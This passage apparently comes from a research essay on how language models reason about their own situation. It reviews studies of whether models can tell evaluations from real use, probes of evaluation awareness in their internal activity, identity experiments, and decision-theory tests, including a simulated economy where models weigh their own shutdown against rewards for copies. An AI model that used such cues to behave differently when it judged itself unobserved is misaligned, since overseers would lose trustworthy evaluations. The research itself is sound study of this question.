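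Bostrom is much more confident that simulators could fool humans. They would need to include only the detail we notice, just as a computer game draws only what the player can see. If someone spotted a mistake, the simulators could edit her memory or restart the simulation from an earlier point. He is sceptical of physics experiments that look for signs of a simulation, since the simulators could fake the results.

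Developers can already restart a program from a saved state and delete what it has learned. But Bostrom's simulators are superintelligent and far more capable than the people they simulate, while developers testing an advanced AI may be less capable than the AI. The developers might miss a mistake that the AI can see, and would then have no reason to restart the test.

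## How language models reason about their own position

An agent that knows what fraction of its runs are tests can work out how likely it is that its current run is one. Language models rarely know this fraction, so they have to judge whether they are being tested from the text they are given. Researchers have measured how well models do this, and have also asked them what they identify with and what Sleeping Beauty should believe in the thought experiment named after her.

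### Telling a test from ordinary use

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use (deployment). The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random deployment transcript. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. The best results were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026).

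Li and colleagues ran a similar test on 12 newer models, with 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from deployment. Each model answered up to five either-or questions about each transcript, such as whether somebody would use the output or grade it. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst, with an AUROC of 0.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 0.89. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers beat that developer's older ones.

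The scores also depend on which model wrote the transcript. When six models judged one another's deployment transcripts, all six scored those by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The writer's identity accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, though ideally it would account for none. The wording of the question matters too. On two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered that the motive was to measure a model's performance, but it usually answered that the same transcripts came from a test.

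AUROC depends only on the order in which a model ranks the transcripts, so a high AUROC doesn't show that the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Calibration also requires knowing how common evaluations are. Suppose a model labels 80% of evaluations and 20% of ordinary conversations as evaluations. The "evaluation" label is right 80% of the time if half of all conversations are evaluations, but only about 4% of the time if one in a hundred is.

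These experiments also test models' beliefs about a finished transcript, often of another model's work, whereas a self-locating belief would be about the conversation the model is in now. In John Perry's example, he likewise believed that a shopper was making a mess without realizing that he was that shopper.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) recorded the internal activity of six open-weight models on 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair stating that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then used the average difference in activity between the two kinds of prompt to separate real users' messages from the questions in an honesty benchmark. In every model, at least one layer gave an AUROC above 0.7. But users' messages and benchmark questions also differ in style, so this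 is only weak evidence that the models represent their own situation.

For each of the same models, at least 93.9% of answers to the honesty benchmark did not mention being tested, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers did. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the activity of four of the models towards the "evaluator" side, those models mentioned tests more often, so the signal can affect what a model writes.

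A model may also not mention a test even when it has been told about it. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) told three models that they were in an evaluation. GLM 5.3 mentioned this in 46% of its responses, Claude Fable 5.1 in 29% and GPT-5.6 Sol almost never. Counting such remarks therefore gives only a lower limit on how often models recognise a test.

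### An estimate of 0.35

In *Can Anthropic's Models Reason Anthropically*, Steve Phelps (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7, during a session of the programming tool Claude Code, how likely it was that their current conversation was part of an evaluation. He told the model to separate its priors from its likelihoods.

The model started from a prior of 5 to 10% that it was being evaluated, since most sessions are ordinary programming work. The question suggested an evaluation, because ordinary users rarely ask such things and no programming task had come before it. A real-looking email address and memory files about earlier work, such as a fault with a laptop's sleep mode, suggested ordinary use. The model settled on a 35% chance of an evaluation. Given its prior, this implies that it judged the evidence as a whole to be 5 to 10 times more likely in an evaluation than in ordinary use.

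Phelps then asked how three changes would affect the figure. The model gave 0.65 if the email address belonged to Anthropic, 0.55 if there were no memory files, and 0.10 if the conversation had begun with 20 turns of debugging.

He also remarked that evaluators run prompts like this thousands of times while ordinary users ask roughly once, and asked what "naive SIA" would give. The model guessed that between 1,000 and 100,000 evaluation instances a year receive such a question, compared with 10 to 100 ordinary ones. It took the ratio to be about 1,000 to 1, which gives a probability of 0.999. It then rejected this figure because the reference class included every instance that gets such a question. It argued that the class should contain only instances that also get a detailed personal history, which evaluators seldom invent. On this basis it estimated 0.45 to 0.55 and finally endorsed 0.45.

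The model was right to narrow the class, but SIA already requires this, because it counts only observers who share all of the agent's evidence, including the memory files. An instance with an empty memory can tell that it is not in this conversation. The figure of 0.999 therefore comes from ignoring some of the evidence. SSA would give the same answer as SIA if the model knew how many instances of each kind there were.

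The model's numbers are inconsistent, however. The personal history would have to be about 1,200 times as common among ordinary users who ask this question as among evaluators who do to bring odds of 1,000 to 1 down to a probability of 0.45. Yet the model had just estimated that deleting the memory files would raise the probability only from 0.35 to 0.55, which changes the odds by a factor of about 2.3. Even replacing the email address with an Anthropic one would change the odds by a factor of only 3.4.

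The model checked its answers for consistency, but the check was circular. It subtracted 0.35 from 0.55 to get 0.20, then subtracted 0.20 from 0.55 to get 0.35 again.

Phelps interprets the change from 0.35 to 0.45 as the model finding and correcting a flaw in its own reasoning. But in his question he had supplied the base rate, told the model not to hedge, and invited it to admit that it had been over- or underconfident. Both figures come from a single session, so they can't show whether the model is well calibrated. If it were, about 35% of the conversations it rates at 0.35 would be evaluations, and Phelps agrees that checking this takes many trials. The right answer in this case is also unclear, since he was testing the model but not as part of a formal evaluation.

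The figures may also partly reflect a habit of giving stock answers. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) prompts a model to estimate how likely a transcript is to come from deployment, using at least seven decimal places and avoiding stock figures such as 0.5 and 0.9. Requiring more decimals may discourage stock answers, but it doesn't make an estimate more accurate.

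### What models identify with

*The Artificial Self* lists six ways to draw the boundary of an AI's self and tests how models respond to different boundaries. In each trial, the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) identified the model with something, such as its weights or a character. The model then rated, on a five-point scale, how much it would like to switch to each of several other identities. Models liked one of these, a version of the weights identity with contradictions planted in it, much less than the rest.

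*Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, a forum post, extended this to 4,200 trials on five models, with a contradictory version of each of six identities. On average, the models rated every coherent identity above its contradictory counterpart. But when the system prompt assigned them a contradictory identity, they often favored keeping it. The assigned identity got the highest average rating in 36 of the 48 combinations of an assigned contradictory identity and a set of alternatives.

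In every combination, GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 preferred the contradictory identity they had. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions but sometimes excused them, for instance as reflecting genuine uncertainty. These ratings show what a model will endorse after reading a prompt, but they are poor evidence that it has a lasting view about whether it is its weights, an instance or a persona.

The assigned identity can also affect what a model does. *The Artificial Self* reports that telling a model to adopt a different identity can change its behaviour as much as giving it different goals. Perrault and Wilder found that a single word can affect a model's choices in a simulated economy, where each instance earns credits by doing tasks and shuts down if it can't pay for its upkeep. The model chooses between packages that affect both its own credits and another instance's.

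Two versions of the prompt differed only in the label for the other instance, which was either the model's "continuation" or a "fork". In both, that instance had a copy of everything the model had read up to that point. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown if a continuation would get 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for a fork. Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly every other instance, whether or not it was a copy. It favoured copies only when told that an evaluation, repeated many times, would measure the average credits a model obtained.

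In Armstrong's example of Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, the most a selfish agent should pay for a coupon depends on which copies it identifies with. The price GPT-5.6 Sol would pay might depend on what the copies are called in the prompt, if its observed choices are typical. But Perrault and Wilder warn that current models' behaviour in such settings changes a lot with the framing, so these results may not carry over to other situations.

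### Sleeping Beauty, Newcomb's problem and copies

*Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, an informal forum post, asked seven models from early 2026 for their "personal answers" to the Sleeping Beauty problem and Newcomb's problem. All seven were thirders and took only the closed box. The post describes itself as an exploration, since a rigorous test would repeat the questions thousands of times. It reports that its author could sometimes persuade Claude to become a double halfer, with 55% confidence, by showing it a series of posts in favour of that view.

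Oesterheld and colleagues tested decision theory more systematically with a benchmark called DTBench. According to the same post, they found in 2024 that more capable models were more likely to take only the closed box. Oesterheld wrote most of the questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that 130 are about a model's own attitudes and 407 have objectively correct answers, on which guessing would score 40%.

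Attitudes are harder to score. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* discusses a question about whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer after noticing that a program will train an agent to behave more in line with causal than evidential decision theory. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times. The benchmark counts this as the causal answer, but someone who rejects causal decision theory could also think that no warning is needed.

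*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested how models treat agents that resemble them. Nine models played a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma after reading how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of the models always defected at 0% and had switched to always cooperating by 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, including 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% but never at 100%.

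The models' written reasoning suggests that the ones that cooperated did so mostly out of self-interest, because they expected a similar player to make the same choice. That expectation justifies cooperating only if a match is likely enough. Suppose the payoffs are those of the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 if only one player defects). If the other player matches your choice with probability q and otherwise does the opposite, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3q and defecting has one of 5 − 4q, so cooperating is better when q is above 5/7. If the other player instead defects whenever it isn't matching you, cooperating is better when q is above 1/3.

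Kundu and colleagues found that models' choices changed with the payoffs roughly as such a calculation predicts, which suggests the models weren't just repeating a standard answer. But some also responded to irrelevant information. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted even to similarity scores that were random noise.

### Answers learned from people

Models are trained on much of what people have written about these puzzles, so a model's answer may repeat a human view without reflecting the model's own situation. The prompt in the forum post named the Sleeping Beauty problem and Newcomb's problem but didn't describe them, so the models had to rely on their training data to interpret the question.

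The post's follow-up question, whether the models would answer differently if the closed box could hold only $1,001 instead of a million dollars, was more revealing. In both versions of Newcomb's problem, the open box holds $1,000. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only the closed box in the new version is worth about $991 on average and taking both is worth about $1,010, even if your choice is evidence of what it predicted. Taking one box is better only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time.

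Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. Grok calculated both averages correctly but still took one box, apparently because that was the familiar answer. Claude also kept its answer, but it reasoned as if the predictor would certainly be right, in which case taking one box is better by a dollar.

Training can also change a model's views without giving it any new arguments. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6 played the Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of itself. Training rewarded each answer according to how well it did against the others in its group. Whatever mix of choices the others made, defecting earned one point more than cooperating, so Kimi learned to defect. After training, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that causal decision theory is the correct theory, though its situation as a program with many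 copies had not changed.

The trained model also seemed to defer to human opinion. It answered "yes" in 18 out of 20 trials when asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy, but never when asked whether LessWrong, a forum whose users often favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in the same game.

Phelps argues that a model's statements about its own consciousness tell us almost nothing, because the model was trained on the philosophy and tends to agree with whoever is asking. He prefers anthropic questions because some of the answers can be checked. That helps, but models were trained on the anthropic literature too. In another of his conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 adapted the doomsday argument to AIs, suggesting that being among the earliest language models is mild evidence that not many more will run. It called this argument suspect, and many people say the same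 of the original.

A model that repeats the human answer of 1/3 may still be correct, since 1/3 may be right both for Beauty and for a program in her position. A test therefore needs cases where the familiar answer is wrong. If heads produces one copy and tails produces nine, a thirder should give heads 10% and a halfer 50%, so a model that answers 1/3 is probably reciting. *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, a Latvian thesis, used software to vary Newcomb-like problems and collected 5,760 answers, about 84% of which favoured evidential decision theory. Varying the problems makes memorised answers less useful, but a model may still have learned from people which theory to prefer.

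A better test would put the model in a real situation of this kind. An experimenter could run a model 1,000 times on the same prompt, use 900 of the answers only for testing and send the other 100 to real users. The prompt would include a truthful log from which the model could work out these numbers, but none of the literature's terminology. Under both SSA and SIA, the model should be 90% sure that it is in a test. In a second batch, with the proportions reversed, it should be 10% sure. The experimenter could then add clues of known reliability, check the model's calibration over many batches, and see whether irrelevant changes, such as calling a copy a fork, affected its answers.

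The rules disagree in some cases, such as when a coin toss decides whether one copy of a model runs or nine. In these cases, the same method can show which rule a model follows but not whether the rule is right, because the experimenter could score the answers per run or per coin toss.

Even then, the model might have learned its rule from people. The most direct way to check would be to train a second model on the same text with all discussion of these puzzles removed. If both models gave the same answers, the first model's answers probably didn't depend on that discussion. This would be expensive, and the filter would have to remove fiction about clones and simulations as well as philosophy papers.
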